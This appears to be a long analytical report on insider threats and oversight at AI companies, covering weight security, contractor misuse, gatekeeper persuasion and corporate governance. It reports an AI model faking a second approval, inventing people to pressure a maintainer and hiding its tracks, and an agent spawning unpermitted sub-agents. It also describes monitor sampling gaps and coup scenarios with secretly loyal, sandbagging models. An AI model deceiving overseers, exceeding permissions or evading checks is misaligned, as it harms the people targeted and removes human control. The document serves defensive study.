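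Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This required no unusual hacking technique, and it avoided immediate detection because the original files never left Google's systems. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was there while Ding was in China. The colleague may not have known about the theft, but the scan shows how easily one employee can help another get around a check.

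In the second case, which is unproven, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Neither case involved copied weights, nor did the alleged sabotage by ByteDance's intern. Three cases are too few to show what insiders usually want, but Ding's shows that a company has secrets besides weights that are worth protecting. RAND later published a separate report on securing algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to train better models with the same hardware. Such an insight may fit on one page or in an engineer's memory, so limiting outgoing data does nothing to protect it. A company can divide the knowledge among teams, but researchers who cannot discuss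 each other's work will progress more slowly and may miss each other's mistakes.

### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were using models they should not have had access to. Anthropic investigated and confirmed this. The Next Web reports that a few people at firms that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to models including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability.

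The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data. Two-party control over the weights did not prevent this, because the contractors could ask the model questions without having the weights.

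The same August report disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had relied on outside firms to vet them. It now says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

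The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It created a common-cause failure by switching off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic had no flagged cases to review and lost its means of noticing that the filters were off.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of these conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clear misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts, but less so about Anthropic's other controls. The company itself concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely.

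### What a second approval leaves open

Making access expire creates more work for approvers, because people who still need the weights must request access again. Suppose 200 engineers need the weights regularly. If access lasts a month, approvers handle about 10 requests on an average working day. If it lasts one day, they handle 200, and approval will probably become as automatic as the nurses' double checks. A company can avoid some of these requests by finding out why so many people need the weights. Many tasks require only a model's answers or a few measurements from inside it, which software can supply without letting anyone copy the weights.

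Exceptions are another weakness. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some existed at the time. It has not published how many remain.

A newer problem is that AI agents can fake a second person's approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of several models with internet access and their usual safeguards off. In one run, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a real software project. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change, according to ai.rud.is. Software that only counts approving accounts would have accepted it. Anthropic's physical key is a better safeguard, provided each approval requires a person to touch the key and no agent can reuse a login that a person has left open.

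An employee's own agents can also act with that employee's access. The August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers holding very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If a colleague had approved the employee's access beforehand, the approval would have covered a person's work, not that of several unsupervised agents. An approver should ask whether agents will use the access and what they could do with it.

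An employee can also misuse a model without access to its weights. Staff may use models that the public cannot, sometimes with fewer filters. Anthropic monitors this use by having other Claude models read samples of it. In August 2026 they checked 25% of the potentially impactful actions that agents took through the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. At 0.2%, if someone made 100 harmful requests, the chance that any would be sampled would be about 18%, and the monitor would still have to recognise the request as harmful. Mowshowitz lists what the monitors look for, and much of it concerns models that deceive their user or sabotage a task, rather than models that give employees the harmful help they asked for.

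A company could require a second approval before anyone turns off a model's filters or logging, though requiring one for every question to the model would be unworkable. The approval should expire, as approval for access to the weights does. If the setting that disabled the contractors' filters had lapsed every 30 days, someone would have had to justify it about 11 times before April 2026.

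## Pressure and persuasion on a single gatekeeper

Two-party control over model weights works only if the approver refuses bad requests. An honest approver may still give way to someone who is patient, sympathetic or persistent. The best-known example comes from free software, where one volunteer often decides what goes into a program that millions of computers run.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. Nearly every version of Linux includes it, and Linux runs most of the world's servers. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it unpaid in his spare time.

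In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. One wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that the project was a hobby. He mentioned that Tan had been helping and might take on a bigger role. Another account replied with sympathy about his health and suggested that he hand over part of the work.

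By early 2023 Tan could add code directly, and soon began publishing new versions. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden flaw that would have let whoever planted it take over many Linux computers over the internet. Tan then urged the organisations that distribute Linux to adopt that version quickly.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that logging in took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced his finding on 29 March 2024. The flaw had reached test versions of several Linux systems but very few of the stable versions that most people use. Nobody has publicly identified Tan. Most people who have studied the case think the complaining accounts belonged to the same person or group, but nobody has proved it.

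Collin's decisions were reasonable given what he knew. He was overloaded, strangers were telling him that he was letting everyone down, and the one person offering to help had done good work for about a year. If one group ran all the accounts, the apparent public demand came from that group.

Sharing the work with Tan also did not create a second check, because Tan could then publish new versions alone, as Collin could. If each release had needed approval from both, Tan would have had to get the flaw past Collin, who might have missed it but would have had a reason to look.

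### Claude Mythos 5 and the maintainer

In a July 2026 hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 used a second account to fake approval of its own code and also tried to persuade a real person to accept the code. AISI had not asked the models to deceive anyone.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a public software project, submitted malicious code to it and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.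 It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

The maintainer refused the code. A bystander had also become suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI learned of the attack separately on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm.

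AISI nevertheless concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal is also very weak evidence that such attempts usually fail. Even if 19 out of 20 maintainers would give in, AISI could still have encountered the one who would refuse.

The conditions were unusual, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

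In October AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

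Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and said that its newer models began the attack far less often in replays. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. People who approve code therefore can't count on the next model behaving better.

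The agent's attempt was much cruder than Jia Tan's. It lasted at most a few days, while Tan spent more than two years building trust. But software can easily wait, and an AI agent could send genuine improvements to hundreds of projects at once and see which maintainers came to rely on it.

### How persuasive AI is

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led the 2025 *Science* study *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people moved when they discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference.

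Models persuaded people most effectively by supplying many factual claims, although the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that the evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to a person helps, and cites an earlier study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Tailoring matters for a gatekeeper because an AI that works with someone every day could learn a great deal about them.

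Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

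The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
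| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

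The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

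When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations.

### From political opinions to a guarded system

These results apply only partly to a security engineer deciding whether to let someone copy model weights. The participants had nothing to protect and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while the engineer could lose a job or cause a disaster. The engineer also has rules to follow, expects some requests to be bad and can look things up.

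An average shift of 13 points would also matter only in close cases. Suppose an approver rates each request from 0 to 100 and accepts anything above 50. A 13-point shift would get a request approved if it started at 40, but not if it started at 10. An attacker would therefore do better to make a request look almost routine than to argue for an outrageous one.

Expertise may help less than one would hope. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the policy and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so these figures can't show how a specialist would do. A specialist judging code or test results that an AI produced may also know less about them than the AI does, and in that respect resemble the less knowledgeable participants.

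The fading of persuasion over time also gives little protection, because an approver only has to be persuaded until they click "approve". If the model's weights leave the developer's control that same day, it doesn't help that the approver has second thoughts months later.

Persistence could also make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had a 2% chance of working and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). Real attempts are not independent, since a gatekeeper who catches one will be warier of the next. But if any one of many gatekeepers can say yes, an attacker can try a different person each time.

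Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts about ways that AI persuasion could undermine human control. The experts differed widely on which were riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work in each setting.

### Blake Lemoine's attachment to LaMDA

A person can also become attached to a model that nobody has set up to persuade them. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began talking to a chatbot system called LaMDA in 2021 to test whether it produced hate speech. The conversations turned to religion, rights and LaMDA's supposed fear of being switched off, and Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient.

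Lemoine presented his case to Google executives in 2022, and they rejected it. He also sought a lawyer for LaMDA and published edited transcripts of his conversations with it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July. It said its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his claims and found that the evidence did not support them. Lemoine told the Washington Post that he had first concluded, in his capacity as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

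Lemoine's job was to check LaMDA, and that work exposed him to it. Whether it was sentient was a reasonable question, since philosophers still disagree about what would make an AI sentient. He believed it was, but he could not release it or keep it running. Someone with the same belief and sole authority over a shutdown might refuse to carry it out, or might help the model escape.

Lemoine's is a single case, famous because his reaction was unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. But chatbots have become far more capable since 2022, and many AI researchers now work with one all day.

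### Remedies for the gatekeeper

None of the experiments described here tested ways to protect a person guarding a system, so the evidence for each remedy is indirect. It is strongest for **limiting how much the AI can write** to the approver, which companies seldom discuss. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its effect on opinions by about 30%, but the experiment changed both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more. A short form with a fixed word limit would be an easy way to apply the idea. The approver should still be able to open the underlying evidence, because a short request can mislead by omission.

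Telling approvers that an AI wrote the request probably won't be enough to protect them from being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

**A second approver who has not talked with the same AI** is the most natural safeguard, and the argument for it is good, although nobody seems to have tested it against AI persuasion. Lemoine's colleagues, who had not taken part in his long conversations, did not share his conclusion. If an AI could talk one approver in five into a bad decision, it would persuade two independent approvers 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about what the hospital trial of nurses implied, the earlier formula gives 12%. The errors of two people who have discussed the request with the same AI could easily be that correlated, because they share a source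 of error, as Bybit's signers did when they all approved what one false screen showed them.

The second approver should form a view before hearing the first approver's. Otherwise, an AI that has persuaded the first approver also gains a trusted human advocate who can influence the second.

**Rotation** has some experimental support, though the evidence is about bribery. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink had people play a game in which one player could bribe another for a favour. Bribes were lower when players changed partners every round than when they kept the same partner, because they had no time to build trust. US bank regulators use a similar idea when they encourage bank staff in sensitive jobs to take two weeks' leave in a row, so that somebody else sees their work.

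Rotating gatekeepers would interrupt a slow campaign like Jia Tan's and limit how long one person spends with a persuasive model. But a new gatekeeper knows less about what normal requests look like, and each change gives the attacker another person to try. The accounts in the XZ case also demanded that the maintainer hand over control. A company should therefore set the schedule in advance, choose the replacement itself, and treat outside pressure for a change as a warning sign.

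**Time to reflect** is harder to assess. In the 2025 *Science* study, roughly two-fifths of the AI's effect remained a month later, so a day's delay would probably leave most of it intact. Waiting is more useful if someone spends the time checking. In the July test, a suspicious bystander examined the code safely, and the maintainer rejected the code. In the XZ Utils case, more than two years passed without anyone having a reason to investigate Tan. For a rare decision that can wait, such as publishing a model's weights, a company could require a fixed delay and name someone to examine the original evidence during it.

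A required delay may also weaken the effect of false urgency, a common pressure tactic. If nobody can approve a request before tomorrow, insisting on an answer today is pointless. Emergency shutdowns are the exception because they have to stay fast.

**Support for overloaded gatekeepers** addresses what made Collin vulnerable. He was tired, unpaid and handling the complaints alone. AI now adds to such volunteers' workload by producing large numbers of bug reports, many of them wrong. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft sifted thousands of AI findings and privately gave six projects a total of 99 checked reports. This saved the maintainers from sorting through the rest, but the pilot did not test whether they became better at resisting pressure. The closest evidence is the hospital research that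 linked heavy workloads to poor double checks.

AI companies are in a better position than Collin was, because they can pay for more approvers and give each one fewer requests to judge. They can also let an approver refer a persistent requester to a security team and stop replying. Collin had no one to pass the complaints to, and only Tan was offering to share the work.

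## When the one person is the chief executive

Extra approvers and a security team help a gatekeeper much less when the pressure comes from the chief executive, who can dismiss them all. The board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, but within five days the company had agreed to take him back.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later added a commercial arm to raise money, but the charity's board kept control so that it could put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. By late 2023 the board's six members were chief executive Sam Altman, fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders.

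On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave staff and investors little further explanation. Helen Toner, one of the outsiders, said the following year that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

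Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

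The board could legally dismiss Altman with only four votes. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. In practice, the directors also needed staff to keep working, investors to keep paying for computers, and a replacement whom both groups would accept. They had not secured any of these, and Microsoft's offer meant that employees could leave without losing much.

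The revolt is weak evidence that the directors were wrong about Altman, because most employees did not know the directors' reasons. Many also stood to lose money, since OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. The revolt is much better evidence that a board needs to prepare before it acts. It should have a successor ready, be able to explain its decision to staff, and know who controls the administrator accounts if the chief executive refuses to leave.

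### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with investors' interests. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

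The committee's power to delay a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss Altman because delaying a release is a narrower step. Few employees would resign over a delay, so the committee could probably order one without risking the whole company.

However, Fortune (2026) reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If the company's directors made a reckless decision, mostly the same people would have to overrule it. Fortune also reports that Altman selected the current board, though this oversimplifies its origins, since D'Angelo kept his seat in the 2023 settlement. Even so, a board on good terms with the chief executive is less likely to confront him. A governance expert quoted in the article argues that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything rash soon, but thinks the arrangement has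 to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company. Unlike most trusts, which are run for particular beneficiaries such as someone's children, this one exists for a purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

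Anthropic added a second source of control when it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before such a sale, describes a special share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

| Group | Power | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
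| The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Has no role in daily management |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors | A majority of them must agree |
| Public shareholders | Cast the other 49.9% | Cannot outvote the co-founders |
| Other employees | Vote on a few specified matters | Have no vote on most decisions |

While all seven co-founders remain, four must agree on how to vote their share. If they can't, its votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. With three left, two would be a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings, so if both were among the last three, they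 could control the vote together. Control would still be less concentrated than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone has long held a majority of the votes.

In October 2026, people from global health, national security, central banking and physics filled four of the five trustee seats. In April, according to Anthropic, the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The Trust could in principle appoint directors who would dismiss the chief executive, which makes it a stronger check than a board whose members the chief executive helped to choose.

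The Trust's power has often been hard to assess because Anthropic kept important documents private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that, under the terms before the share sale, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

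In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as their share lasts. If he is right, Anthropic has given formal powers to much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's board, a chief executive backed by the staff. This protects the company from a mistaken or captured Trust, but it also makes the Trust weakest against a popular leader.

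The Trust can also lose its majority by not filling a seat, as it had on 7 October. The board had seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill, but one of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but in a 3–3 split over a risky model, his side would have won.

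### What the Trust gained in April 2026

On 29 April 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to give the Trust more access to information. The Trust can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic 2026). The Trust already had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. These powers address a weakness in oversight, because directors who learn about safety only from the chief executive cannot easily tell when they are being misled.

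None of the April changes lets the Trust block a release. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

An exception applies when Anthropic justifies a risky model in large part by arguing that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves reports, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the exception applies. It would be safer for the Trust to decide that.

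The policy also protects employees who report violations. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one person who receives it must be a board member. The policy has no similar rule for a report about the chief executive, although the board gets quarterly updates on all reports.

### When leaders no longer need people

The employees who brought Altman back by threatening to leave could have stopped him the same way if he had ordered something most of them thought monstrous. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check in companies and governments. Their report considers how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize control of a country.

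Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, delay it or tell others about it. A leader who could replace these people with AI would not need their consent. The researchers have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can run in millions of copies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

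Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose the plotter uses 100 copies of one AI model instead, and there is a 5% chance that its training makes it refuse such orders. Because the copies share the same weights, they will tend to obey or refuse together, so the chance that none refuses could be close to 95%.

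Both figures are illustrative. Real plotters choose their recruits carefully, and soldiers influence one another, so 0.6% is probably too low. Copies of a model can behave differently when they see different information. Still, replacing many people with one model turns many separate decisions into something close to a single decision, made during training. This could also work against the plotter, since a model that reliably refused would deny them the whole workforce at once.

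### How AI could concentrate power

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Open loyalty could come about without anyone planning a coup. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and the armed forces might deploy them quickly under the threat of war. If the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. In a company, managers might want AI systems that do engineering work to follow any lawful instruction, because extra ethical limits would slow the work. Grok repeatedly looked up Elon Musk's opinions, which was a crude example of a model favouring its owner, though it gave him no power over anyone.

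A coup would not require an army made up entirely of robots. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the rest of the military did not intervene.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person's or group's interests. The researchers describe how a chief executive might spread one:

1. The company replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions.
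2. The chief executive tells these systems to train the next model to be secretly loyal.
3. The new model behaves normally in tests and helps to make its successors loyal too.
4. Other organisations, eventually including the military, adopt the later models without knowing about the loyalty.

In 2025 the researchers thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a model unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work by people and the deception developers could train into a model was easy to detect. Less of that work now needs people, at least at Anthropic, where Claude writes a large majority of the new code. A chief executive who wanted a secret loyalty would therefore need fewer people to help, and fewer people would read the code that created it, though this isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

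One company can gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI, and so can a few people inside a company. A single organisation could end up far ahead if costs rise, its research suddenly accelerates, or a government merges the leading projects. Inside that organisation, leaders might restrict dangerous capabilities to a few people for good security reasons, then exempt themselves. A chief executive might demand unmonitored use of the best model, arguing that monitoring wastes time or creates legal risks.

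These factors reinforce each other. An openly loyal AI workforce can build secret loyalties into later models, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties from auditors who have only weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate its owner's AI capabilities.

The researchers call the risk "alarmingly high" but believe that countermeasures could reduce it to very low levels if work begins immediately. This is a judgement, because nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup and so there is no past rate to calculate a probability from.

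### Rules, audits and shared access

The simplest remedy is a set of rules that apply to leaders as well as staff. Forethought recommends that companies train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties into them. Secret loyalties need a separate ban because building one might not be illegal. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

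The researchers accept that a leader might repeal these rules, but expect the rules to help anyway. A government cannot change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing a right they already had. Many leaders might also be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend months dismantling safeguards first. This is plausible, though it is hard to know how many leaders are opportunists. The argument is also a reason to adopt the rules early, before anyone knows who would gain from removing them.

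Audits look for secret loyalties that someone has already built. The researchers want auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 supports this level of access. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

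Four teams are a very small sample, and all of them knew there was probably something to find. The experiment's designers also weren't using a more capable AI to try to defeat the audit, as a determined chief executive might. Auditors should therefore test themselves regularly on models with planted loyalties, just as a company can test approvers with planted requests.

Preventing someone from inserting the loyalty is better still. A company can divide the development process among teams so that nobody controls all of it, and have several people review the code. It can also record a hash of the finished model in several places to reveal later tampering. The hash would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, because it would be computed from the already compromised model.

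Sharing access addresses the danger that one person has much better AI than everyone else. Forethought recommends different treatment for different capabilities:

- **Strategy:** share it widely, and at least with employees, auditors and representatives of all political parties.
- **AI research:** give employees and auditors access, so that they can check for sophisticated secret loyalties.
- **Hacking:** give it first to people who protect critical systems, and watch how they use it.
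- **Military research:** keep it restricted, but under the supervision of several government bodies.

An opposition party that could get strategic advice from the same AI model as the president would be harder to outmanoeuvre. But it would need enough computing power as well as permission to use the model, because a president running a million copies would still have a large advantage over an opposition running ten.

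### A model that refuses its developer

Anthropic has tried to train Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. The training uses a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The version published in January 2026 includes this instruction. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some of those others would have.

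Claude's constitution lists several questions about legitimacy. Is someone gaining power by a fair process, such as an election, or by fraud or force? Will courts, a free press or other institutions still be able to hold them to account? Are they acting openly? Claude has to weigh these questions in ordinary cases, since businesses and politicians seek advantages all the time. But helping with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things it must never do, whatever the argument.

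Claude should not follow an order just because it comes from inside Anthropic. If it has strong evidence that someone there is training it without authorisation, or that the company's official processes are involved in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

Claude may refuse an illegitimate order from the chief executive, but it should not resist retraining, so a chief executive who controls the training process can replace it with a model that obeys. In that case, the refusal only delays the chief executive. It gives lasting protection only if retraining also requires the cooperation of people who might say no.

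The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models but not every specialised model the company trains. A chief executive might find it easiest to ask for a version without the usual safeguards. Forethought suggests avoiding such versions where possible, or requiring several people's permission to use them. It notes that researchers can also weaken a model's refusals when they train it further for ordinary reasons, and that nobody yet has a robust defence against this.

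Finally, a model may break a rule it was trained to follow. Claude Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, although Anthropic had trained it to be honest. It is also difficult to test how reliably a model would refuse its own developer, because a test scenario may look different from a real order from the chief executive.

### Security against the chief executive

Anthropic recommends that developers guard even against their own chief executives once AI can dramatically speed up AI research. It thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, meaning rules for how staff may use the company's own models. Controls or monitoring should then restrict the ability of all staff to get around those rules, "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is therefore mainly about a leader misusing the models from inside the company. This fits the danger Forethought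 describes, since a chief executive who already runs the company has little need to steal the model weights.

No company, including Anthropic, claims to meet this standard. The recommendation appears in a column of ambitious proposals for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises less in the column for its own plans. Its planned AI search of its development records will also look for training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, which might expose an attempt to insert a secret loyalty. But if everyone who receives the alerts reports to the chief executive, the search may not restrain that executive.

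Anthropic commits itself to more in one situation. If it has a model above the automation threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that the catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed. Anthropic says it has met the threshold, so whether the commitment applies now depends on whether it has a clear lead. That condition is sensible because a chief executive could misuse a model most easily when the company has a large lead, but it means the promise has no effect while rivals are close behind.

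A company that wanted to meet the standard would have to put some controls beyond the chief executive's reach. Suppose a chief executive asks for unlogged use of a model without safeguards and says it is for a secret merger. The system could require approval from a director whom the chief executive did not choose, and send the logs to a board committee with its own technical staff. The head of security could have the right to refuse, and any attempt to dismiss them could have to go to the board first. Anthropic already has some of what this requires, including a board committee on safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the committee's members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's published plans do not give the committee the role described here.

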